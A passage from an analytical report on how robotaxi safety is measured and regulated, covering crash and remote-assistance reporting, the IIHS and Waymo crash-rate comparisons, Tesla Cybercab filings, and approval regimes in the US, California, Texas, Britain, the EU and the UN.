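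California lawmakers tried to extend disengagement reporting to paid services. Their bill would have required reports from deployed vehicles as well as test vehicles from July 2025, but the requirement never took effect.

The closest substitute is how often a car stops for remote assistance. Waymo's cars in California did so about once every 200 miles, by Hubbard's figures, which come from Waymo's filings with the state utilities commission. The DMV's new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), so these filings should continue.

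Remote assistance counts have the same main flaw as disengagement counts. A company can reduce them by programming its cars to request help less often and proceed when uncertain. A falling count is a good sign only if stranded cars, traffic violations and crashes don't rise at the same time. The type of help also matters, but a total counts confirming that a lane is closed the same as stopping a car that was about to enter it.

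Stranded cars are harder to hide, because they block other people. Until this year the DMV learned about them from social media and the news. In 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority had to rely on 911 calls, and found stops lasting from minutes to hours. It thought the calls captured only a fraction of the stops, since many happened late at night with few people around. The new quarterly reports should be much more complete, and police and fire departments can check them against their own logs.

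The new reports may still miss some serious disruptions. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. But a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then continues without a human driver doesn't clearly meet the definition of an immobilization, so many of those 1,593 stops might never have appeared in the new reports. Counting every stop in a live lane that lasts longer than a fixed time would be simpler and leave the company less to interpret.

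For a service that still has safety monitors aboard, as Tesla's did in Austin, it would be natural to count their interventions. Those counts would need the same details as any other takeover data, including the car's location and the monitors' instructions. California can't require those figures for rides in Texas, and its rules don't cover Waymo's stops in Phoenix or Apollo Go's in Wuhan.

Even in California, the public may not see everything that companies file. The California DMV draft lets companies black out confidential business information before any release under the public records law. The immobilization reports will be less useful to outsiders if companies black out the times, places and durations.

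## Reading crash records against human driving

Crashes measure harm more directly than disengagements do, and American companies must report crashes both during tests and after launch. But these records are hard to compare with human driving, because robotaxi companies must report even collisions so slight that most human drivers wouldn't report them.

### What companies must report

NHTSA has collected these reports since June 2021 under its Standing General Order (SGO). The order applies to 106 companies, including carmakers, automation suppliers and robotaxi operators, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). A company must report a crash on a US public road if its ADS was active during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, so switching the system off just before impact doesn't remove the duty. The deadlines below come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General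 Order 2021-01* (2025), the version in force since June 16, 2025.

| Crash involving a vehicle with an ADS | Report due |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Any other crash with damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month |
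| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report required |

A company must file a report even if it knows of the crash only from a news story or an unverified complaint. Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can cost the company $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

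Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was driving in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Losing the narrative matters most, because researchers need it to judge how bad a crash was. IIHS researchers who read hundreds of narratives found redactions in nearly all of them, and some were blacked out completely.

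NHTSA has amended the order three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) left the crash-reporting duties essentially unchanged. The 2023 amendment set a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes and redefined when a system counts as engaged, according to the lawyers Walters and Watkins (2023). The 2025 amendment made bigger changes. It extended the deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five, introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. A fall in reports after June 2025 therefore doesn't prove that the cars improved.

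### Why raw counts mislead

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding safety defects. Reports of minor crashes help with that, but they make a robotaxi's count much higher than a human driver's would be for the same driving. People generally have to report only crashes with an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. By contrast, Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

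The files also contain duplicates and incidents so minor that they were barely crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. NHTSA warns that companies sometimes labeled driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems (ADS), or the reverse.

IIHS researchers concluded from Waymo's crash reports that its driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. A simple comparison of crash rates using the same reports makes Waymo look 83% worse. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo reported 372 crashes on public roads with no human driver in the car, over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 crashes per million miles. Police recorded 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas.

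### How the insurance institute reached 68%

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts with every ADS crash report from July 2021 to December 2024 and narrows the list in steps.

| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads, with the ADS driving and a usable narrative | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
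| Of those, crashes involving Waymo | 89 |
| Of those, crashes with no human driver in the Waymo | 64 |

To narrow the count from 736 to 159, the three researchers read the narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and the company's well-known name. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged a police report unlikely. They accepted a judgment when two of the three agreed and discussed the remaining cases.

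Waymo had 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 901,525 crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both figures exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, or 68% lower. The random error in this ratio comes almost entirely from Waymo's small crash count, so dividing and multiplying the ratio by exp(1.96/√64), or about 1.28, gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's rate was therefore 60% to 75% lower, allowing only for chance.

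Judging the narratives is the weakest step. The researchers were sure about only 25 of the 64 crashes and marked the other 39 "maybe". They counted all 64, which is the cautious choice because counting only the 25 would have raised the reduction to 88%.

They also believe their method overstates how many crashes reached the police, because only 68% of the crashes they called police-reportable had any recorded police involvement. But 16% of the 577 crashes they rejected, or about 92, also had police involvement. That brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's count is too low in the same proportion, the reduction is 64%.

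Only a much bigger error would reverse the result. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the distance Waymo drove. For Waymo's count to reach that number, the researchers would have had to be wrong about 139, or 45%, of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they rejected.

The results by city are much less certain. The ranges below allow for chance in Waymo's counts.

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference | 95% range |
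|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 555,000 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

The Austin result rests on too few crashes to show whether Waymo crashes more or less often than human drivers. Waymo had two crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1.9. Its crash rate would have been 48% below the human rate with one crash and 55% above it with three.

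Waymo's mix of miles across the cities also differed from human drivers', so the combined human rate isn't quite the right comparison. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

### Waymo's figures and the insurance claims

Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times the distance, 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026. The cars had about 183 crashes in which anyone was hurt, 82% fewer than human drivers would have had. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 79% to 85% for injury crashes, and from 85% to 99% for serious crashes, of which there were only three.

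Waymo's longer record is enough to settle some questions that the IIHS study could not. In Austin, Waymo has now driven 21 million miles with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, so the rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Waymo now reports nine crashes that injured cyclists, and human drivers would have had 65.

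Both sources find that Waymo has reduced some kinds of crash much more than others. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

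Insurance claims are a separate check because they are filed by people seeking money from the operator, whereas crash reports come from the operator itself. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo and colleagues) covered 3.8 million Waymo miles. By Waymo's account, it found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims. By the 3/r rule, zero claims in 3.8 million miles shows only that the rate of bodily injury claims is below about 0.8 per million miles.

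Their later study covered about 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when the study compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The advantage a new car has over an old one, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy, therefore seems to explain little of Waymo's lead. However, outsiders can rarely get claims data, and a claim can arrive long after the crash.

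### What the reports show without mileage

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate its crash rate. In the IIHS sample, Cruise had 32 police-reportable driverless crashes in San Francisco and Waymo had 25. Cruise's crash rate would have matched the human rate there if its cars had driven about 13 million driverless miles, and would have been twice the human rate if they had driven half that distance. The crash reports can't show which distance is closer to what Cruise actually drove.

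Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examines whether automated cars have the same kinds of crashes as human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang reduced 3,773 filings from all operators to 2,450 separate incidents, used a language model to sort the narratives into federal crash types, and compared the driverless crashes of 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

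Two differences held up under every definition Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share among human drivers' crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was between a fifth and just over half of the human share. These are shares, not rates, so a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

Jang approximates a crash rate using rear-end crashes. How often other drivers hit a car from behind roughly reflects how much it is driven, so it can stand in for mileage. Among human drivers, each rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck, a ratio of one to one. Automated cars struck another vehicle from behind only 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. The method fails if automated cars brake so abruptly that they get hit from behind more often, because the ratio would then make them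 look safer than they are. The IIHS figures suggest this isn't happening with Waymo, whose cars were hit from behind no more often per mile than human-driven ones. Without Waymo's crashes, Jang's ratio is 14 to 100, but the range runs from 0 to 45.

Jang also found that the language model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. Companies write the narratives, and the model's answers tended to follow the companies' framing despite instructions to use only the geometry of the contact. The IIHS researchers also relied on narratives to decide which vehicle struck the other, so their findings on that point may have the same weakness. Their overall rate depends less on that decision, because they counted crashes regardless of which vehicle struck the other.

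### Testing the comparison

Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That figure comes from national data, and Waymo concedes that under-reporting may differ in its cities and that it can't easily put a confidence interval on the figure. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The reduction in airbag crashes is 82% without any such correction.

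Waymo's own count may also be slightly too low. The 2025 text of the SGO no longer requires the company to report every crash with an alleged injury, although the company says it does. For example, if a driver runs into a stopped Waymo, complains of a sore neck but doesn't go to a hospital, and the damage is under $1,000, Waymo doesn't have to report the crash. Waymo may report such crashes anyway, and they are probably rare, because a collision hard enough to hurt someone usually causes more than $1,000 in damage.

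Empty vehicles are a bigger problem for the injury figures because they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS count, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. Jang found injuries in 28% of all driverless crashes and 44% of those with a passenger aboard, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Jang cautions that trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed.

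Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and points to its airbag figure. The airbag figure is a good answer because empty cars don't affect it. A harsher test removes the under-reporting correction and raises Waymo's injury count by Jang's ratio of 44 to 28, as if every car had carried a passenger. The reduction in injury crashes is then about 59%, much less than 82% but still large.

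Empty miles also add traffic. Waymo argues that total crashes would rise only if its service increased total driving by more than 80%. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

Tow-aways make automated cars look worse than they are, because operators often tow a car that has little damage but can't resume driving itself. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes appear to be ten times as common among automated cars as among human-driven ones. If only the other vehicle's tow counts, no backing crashes remain. The main IIHS and Waymo results avoid this problem, because the IIHS researchers considered why each car needed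 a tow and Waymo doesn't use towing as a measure.

Neither comparison covers freeways. In the IIHS data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened there. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare and plans to report them separately. It also says crash rates are generally higher late at night, but it can't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS count happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles at night than people do, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo.

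Waymo employees chose the methods behind its figures. The company points out that peer-reviewed journals have published those methods, that the crash counts come from legally required reports, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is more independent, since the institute paid for it and its own staff judged the crashes. But it still relies on mileage and crash narratives from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. The insurance studies aren't fully separate either, because three of the six people who wrote the first one also worked on Waymo's crash papers. California's new quarterly mileage reports should at least let people check whether Waymo gives regulators the same totals that it publishes.

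### Why the San Francisco results differ

IIHS found a 35% reduction in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90%. Part of the gap arises because the two figures count different things.

| San Francisco | Waymo per million miles | Human drivers per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |
| IIHS, injury crashes only | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
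| Waymo, injury crashes only | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

The IIHS result is much closer to Waymo's when both count only injuries. The 35% figure probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. In the San Francisco area, 53% of police-reported crashes involved an injury, compared with 44% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. That suggests the police around San Francisco record fewer minor crashes, which lowers the overall human crash rate but affects the injury rate much less. Teoh and colleagues also noticed a suspicious jump in the San Francisco area's official mileage, from 8.2 billion in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024. If the jump is an error, the human crash rate for 2024 is too low.

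The remaining difference comes mainly from the human benchmark, which is about five times as high in Waymo's data. The under-reporting correction accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from the choice of streets. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's driverless cars then operated roughly within San Francisco County. Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

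Waymo also counts more injuries against itself than the IIHS researchers did, at 0.67 per million miles instead of 0.31, partly because it includes minor ones that they thought nobody would have reported. The IIHS figure rests on only five crashes, so some of the gap could be chance. Waymo's 0.67 is 64% below the IIHS benchmark after the benchmark is corrected for under-reporting.

Waymo's choice of streets is better in principle, because a taxi that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. IIHS defends the wider area as reasonable and easier to define. But a 3.6-fold difference in the benchmark is too large to accept on the company's word. Waymo publishes human crashes, human mileage and its own mileage for small squares of the map, so an outside researcher could redo the weighting. Until someone does, it is safer to rely on 64% than 90% for San Francisco, though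 the true reduction is probably between the two.

### Tesla's robotaxis and Cybercabs

Tesla files crash reports under the same order. On September 3, 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs into service in Austin, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. In November, news sites reported that Cybercabs had crashed eight times in two months.

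Several articles reporting eight Cybercab crashes rely on the same set of filings by Tesla, so they amount to one piece of evidence. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) repeats a count by the news site Electrek. *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (AutoPro, 2026), a Vietnamese article, attributes the count to records that NHTSA released on November 16.

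Webtekno's Turkish article *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the eight crashes happened in driverless taxi service, with the Cybercab moving at about 5 mph or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests with a test driver. A crash rate for the taxi service should therefore count only the four crashes in service, none of which had a reported injury.

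Those four crashes could have come from a safe service or an unsafe one. In the IIHS sample, about a quarter of crashes at 1 to 10 mph were serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. Suppose one of Tesla's four was. If Cybercabs drove 100,000 driverless miles in those two months, their rate was 10 crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 3.48 in Austin. If they drove a million miles, their rate was less than a third of the human one. NHTSA's estimate that there are about 1,000 Cybercabs doesn't help to work out the mileage, because only a few of them were carrying passengers at launch. Even if Tesla published the exact mileage, a rate based on one crash would be too uncertain to be of much use.

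Other filings leave it unclear who was driving. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported four more Tesla crash reports in July. One of them, number 13781-15395, classed a Model Y crash as a remote operator collision. A person may have been steering from elsewhere, since Tesla has said its remote staff can drive the cars. But the federal data don't distinguish remote driving from remote advice, and Cruise used the "remote" label for its driverless crashes in general. If a person was steering, the crash counts against Tesla's service but shows little about its software.

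*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, claims that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles and that remote operators intervened five times. The crash counts can come from NHTSA, but the miles can't, because the order doesn't require companies to report them. The newsletter's figures on airbag crashes are for Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, not for the robotaxis. The claim about rising crashes is a good reason to ask Tesla for its mileage, but it doesn't establish that the company's taxis are more dangerous than human drivers, and Tesla's filings don't show that they are safer.

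Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. That would allow crash rates to be calculated for Tesla, Zoox and any later entrant, though only for their American driving. NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged for now, but it plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would give the agency another chance to require companies to report mileage.

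## Who gives permission and what they check

Governments control the launch of driverless taxis in two basic ways. Where the law requires approval before launch, a public authority examines the company's evidence and can refuse permission. Under self-certification, the company declares that its vehicle meets the legal standards and puts it on the road. The authority can then test the vehicle, investigate problems and order a recall.

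Self-certification works well when the law sets a test that anyone can repeat. A carmaker knows the stopping distance the brake standard allows, and a regulator can buy the car and test whether it meets that limit. American law has no such test for automated driving, so a company can truthfully certify its taxi without claiming anything about how well it drives.

### What the US government checks

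Traditionally, the federal government set standards for the vehicle, while the states licensed the driver. That division doesn't work when the driver is part of the vehicle. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are designed mainly around human-driven vehicles. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags, but none tests whether a car yields to a pedestrian or stops for a school bus.

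A robotaxi based on an ordinary car, such as Waymo's Jaguars, can meet all these standards, so Waymo needed no federal approval to remove the driver. A company needs an exemption only if its vehicle lacks something the standards require. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes two kinds. A special exemption covers purposes such as research and demonstrations. Zoox held one for its car, which has no steering wheel or pedals, but NHTSA barred it from charging fares under that exemption. A general exemption allows commercial use. A company can apply for one on any of four grounds, including that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

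Zoox received a general exemption on that ground on July 31, 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), it waives parts of eight standards for two years. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles each year.

In its narrow decision, NHTSA compared the vehicle's equipment with that of an ordinary car, checking, for example, whether it stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and that it has no authority to demand a higher level of safety when it decides on an exemption.

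The exemption gives NHTSA some control over how Zoox operates. The agency sets the terms of service in an "operational authorization", which it can widen or tighten as the technology changes. It also requires Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, according to Carrier Management (2026). NHTSA has more say over Zoox's service than over Waymo's, which is many times larger, only because Zoox's car lacks standard equipment.

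That control may not last, because NHTSA is rewriting the equipment standards for vehicles without manual controls. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the rewrite is finished. By July the agency had proposed changes to the rules on gear displays, wipers, defrosters, tire placards and brakes. Carter's (2026) *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* reported that it proposed further equipment rules in October, including cyan lights for automated vehicles. These changes make sense because software doesn't need some of the equipment that human drivers do. But if they take effect before there is a standard for driving, a company like Zoox could launch without the conditions that now come with an exemption.

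Tesla has launched the Cybercab without asking for an exemption from federal safety standards. In September NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car meets those standards. Bode, a critic of Tesla writing on the blog Techdirt, quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, who thinks the investigation shows that NHTSA is frustrated with the company. If Tesla's certification holds up, the Cybercab's equipment is legal, but that won't show that the car drives safely.

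### The plan for a federal driving test

NHTSA announced on March 10, 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving. In July its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described the plan in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency will identify "behavioral competencies", things an automated car must be able to do, and devise tests to measure them. The skill tests in the University of Michigan assessment work similarly.

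Such a test is hard to write because federal law requires a standard to be practicable and objective, and Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets it. A company that knows the exact test can tune its software to pass and still have a car that fails when a cyclist appears two seconds earlier than in the test. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing a range of speeds, distances and positions and letting the tester choose within it, so that the company would know the rule without knowing which combination it would face.

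The work is at an early stage. The government's regulatory agenda scheduled a first request for public comment, which comes before a proposed rule, for October 2026. Morrison aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. But the three-year, $5 million research consortium that NHTSA is funding to help develop the standards would run until July 2029, counting from its announcement. In *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, the law firm Sidley doubts that the standards will be final under this administration.

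No federal review of driving safety will fill the gap in the meantime. In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed a voluntary scheme to evaluate and oversee automated vehicles, but the agency has since withdrawn the proposal.

Congress has been trying to legislate for nearly a decade. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have allowed far more exempted vehicles, but the Senate never approved it. A 2026 bill of the same name would raise the annual limit from 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer to 90,000 and require companies to prepare a safety case. The 2,500 limit still applied when Zoox got its exemption.

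### California's permits, step by step

California requires approval before launch. Under the April 2026 rules, a company with a permit to test with a safety driver must drive at least 50,000 miles before it applies for a driverless testing permit. It must then drive another 50,000 miles without a safety driver before it applies for a deployment permit, which covers carrying the public for a fare. It must drive these miles throughout the operating conditions it wants approved, so 50,000 miles in one suburb in sunny weather would not be enough for a citywide service.

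The company reports its test mileage, crashes and hard braking with each application. Before driverless testing it also reports system failures, and before deployment it reports stranded cars. It must tell local authorities which roads and hours it plans to use, but it doesn't need their consent.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a "comprehensive description" of a safety case and a description of the evidence behind it. A description might omit weaknesses in the evidence, such as the fact that every oncoming car in 5,000 simulated left turns obeyed the speed limit. But the department can ask for more information and bring in outside experts. The law firm Covington expects it to judge the substance of each safety case, well beyond checking that the forms are complete. Covington contrasts this with the voluntary safety reports that NHTSA has for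 nearly a decade encouraged companies to publish, which NHTSA neither approves nor comments on.

The company also certifies that it "is satisfied" that its vehicles are safe, and signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Under the old rules, the test was whether the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". Neither version sets a maximum crash rate, and the new rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so two applicants with the same evidence could get different decisions. For a driverless service, the DMV must give public notice at least 30 days before it approves the application.

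Once a company has a deployment permit, it must apply again if it wants to make any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- driving in conditions that the permit excluded
- a new vehicle make or model
- different days or hours

The company must drive at least 25,000 more test miles and update its safety case. New software releases are not on the list of changes that need the DMV's approval first. A company would need approval to add Sunday service, but it could replace the software that plans every maneuver without approval if the car kept to the same streets and hours.

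Since July 1, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The notice is not a fine, but it gives the DMV a record of the violation. California will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026) in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Companies must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. If officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it.

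If a service goes wrong, the DMV can now restrict it instead of shutting it down. It can reduce the number of cars, bar them from an area or type of road, limit their speed, restrict the hours or weather in which they drive, or require a person on board. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways in November. It can also suspend a permit if the company gave it misleading information.

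### What 50,000 miles can show

By Waymo's own benchmark, human drivers in its cities are in a crash with an injury about once every 265,000 miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would have an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without such a crash. Even a fleet with ten times that rate would have a 15% chance.

| How often something happens | Chance of seeing it at least once in 50,000 miles |
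|---|---|
| Every 200 miles (Waymo's recent rate of stops for remote assistance) | Almost certain, with about 250 expected |
| Every 10,000 miles | 99% |
| Every 50,000 miles | 63% |
| Every 265,000 miles (an injury crash at the human rate) | 17% |
| Every 100 million miles (a death at the urban human rate) | 0.05% |

By the 3/r rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate. The 25,000 miles for a new area would rule out only rates above about 32 times the human rate. Combining the two 50,000-mile stages adds little evidence, because a safety driver is there to prevent crashes during the first.

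The 50,000-mile requirement is still useful because a company that has driven that far will have found most of the faults that strand its cars every few days, and its staff will have practiced retrieving stranded cars. But the requirement sets no maximum number of crashes, so the other evidence has to show whether the cars are safe.

California could require more test miles. It requires heavy trucks to drive 500,000 miles at each stage, although much of that can be in other states. Showing that a taxi fleet is no worse than human drivers on injuries would take about 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash. A large company with a hundred cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover that in 40 days, which is a short delay, but a small company with ten cars would need more than a year. Other people on the road would be exposed to the cars during those miles, so the company would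 still need a convincing safety case before it started.

### The separate permit to carry passengers

A DMV permit lets a company put its cars on the road, but to charge fares it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission requires a passenger safety plan that explains how riders will find the right car, get out safely and reach the company during a trip, and what staff will do if someone threatens a rider. The plan must also work for disabled passengers.

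The commission leaves it to the DMV to judge how well the cars drive. In Waymo's latest expansion, the DMV approved the Ojai van and new areas in Northern and Southern California on November 21, 2025. Waymo sent the commission its revised passenger plan in January. In May, commission staff asked for more information on how the company keeps unaccompanied children out of the cars and protects riders during large disruptions. They approved the plan on August 14, 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

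San Diego's transit agency had protested, partly because it feared stopped Waymos would block its trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the protest without deciding whether the fear was justified. Staff could consider only whether the passenger plan met the commission's rules, and they said safe operation on the road was a matter for the DMV. The transit agency's demand for local control belonged in a separate policy proceeding.

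*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reported in November that local transportation officials had renewed their demand for local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. The commission had rejected giving every city a veto in an earlier decision because a company could end up with dozens of different rulebooks. But a transit agency knows where its tracks are and how often trams pass, and the state could require the DMV to answer the agency's objections without giving anyone a veto.

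### Texas and Arizona

Texas and Arizona rely mainly on companies' own statements about their vehicles. For years, Texas had no permit for driverless cars and barred cities from regulating them. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, created a state authorization that companies have needed since 2026 to run a commercial driverless service. To get it, a company states that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop if the system fails, and files a plan for police and firefighters. The state doesn't require a minimum number of test miles or a safety case, but it can suspend or restrict an authorization if the cars endanger the public.

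Arizona asks for a similar statement and a police plan before a company removes the driver, and for an ordinary ride-hailing permit before the company carries passengers. The state can also stop a company, as it did in March 2018, when the governor suspended Uber's tests after one of its cars, with a safety driver aboard, killed a pedestrian in Tempe. A state that relies on this power needs to learn of serious failures quickly, and federal crash reports now make that easier.

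Nevada also has its own approval process. After receiving its federal exemption, Zoox still had to satisfy regulators in Nevada and California before it could charge for rides, according to Smart Cities Dive.

NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace this patchwork. Federal vehicle standards generally override state standards on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. A federal driving test could therefore weaken California's review even if the test covered much less. Covington already sees a possible conflict over California's requirements for voice links and a cabin light that shows when the system is driving.

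### Britain, Europe and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires approval before launch. The government will authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, judged against the "careful and competent" standard. One company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and a service with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, which puts more pressure on a company to report safety problems than the threat of losing a permit would. Ministers must monitor how authorized vehicles perform and publish an annual report.

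Most of this is not yet in operation. The government has planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027 and to let passenger pilots start from spring 2026 under a separate permit. For a taxi-like service, that permit requires the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which gives London a power that San Diego lacks.

The European Union has had a type-approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer submits its safety evidence to a national authority, which audits the company's safety management and has the vehicle tested. The original rules limited each approved type to 1,500 vehicles a year. Member states still decide where an approved vehicle may run and who may carry passengers. Germany, for example, requires separate approval of the operating area. An authority can withdraw its approval or order a recall if the vehicle turns out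 to be dangerous.

On June 24, 2026, countries meeting at the United Nations adopted a common set of rules for automated driving. The draft came from a UN working party, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* put it out for comment in January. The draft sets requirements for the driving itself and also requires a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after launch. The rules come in two legal forms because the countries belong to different treaties.

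The UN regulation is for countries that use type approval, such as those of the European Union, Britain and Japan. When one of them approves a system, the others that apply the regulation generally accept the approval. A new UN regulation takes effect no sooner than six months after countries receive formal notice of it, so this one was not yet in force in early December. The parallel global technical regulation is for countries such as the United States and China. Both voted for it, so they must consider it for their own law but don't have to adopt it. NHTSA would have trouble turning a safety case into a federal standard, because American law requires an objective test and a reviewer has to judge whether a safety case's argument is convincing.

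### China

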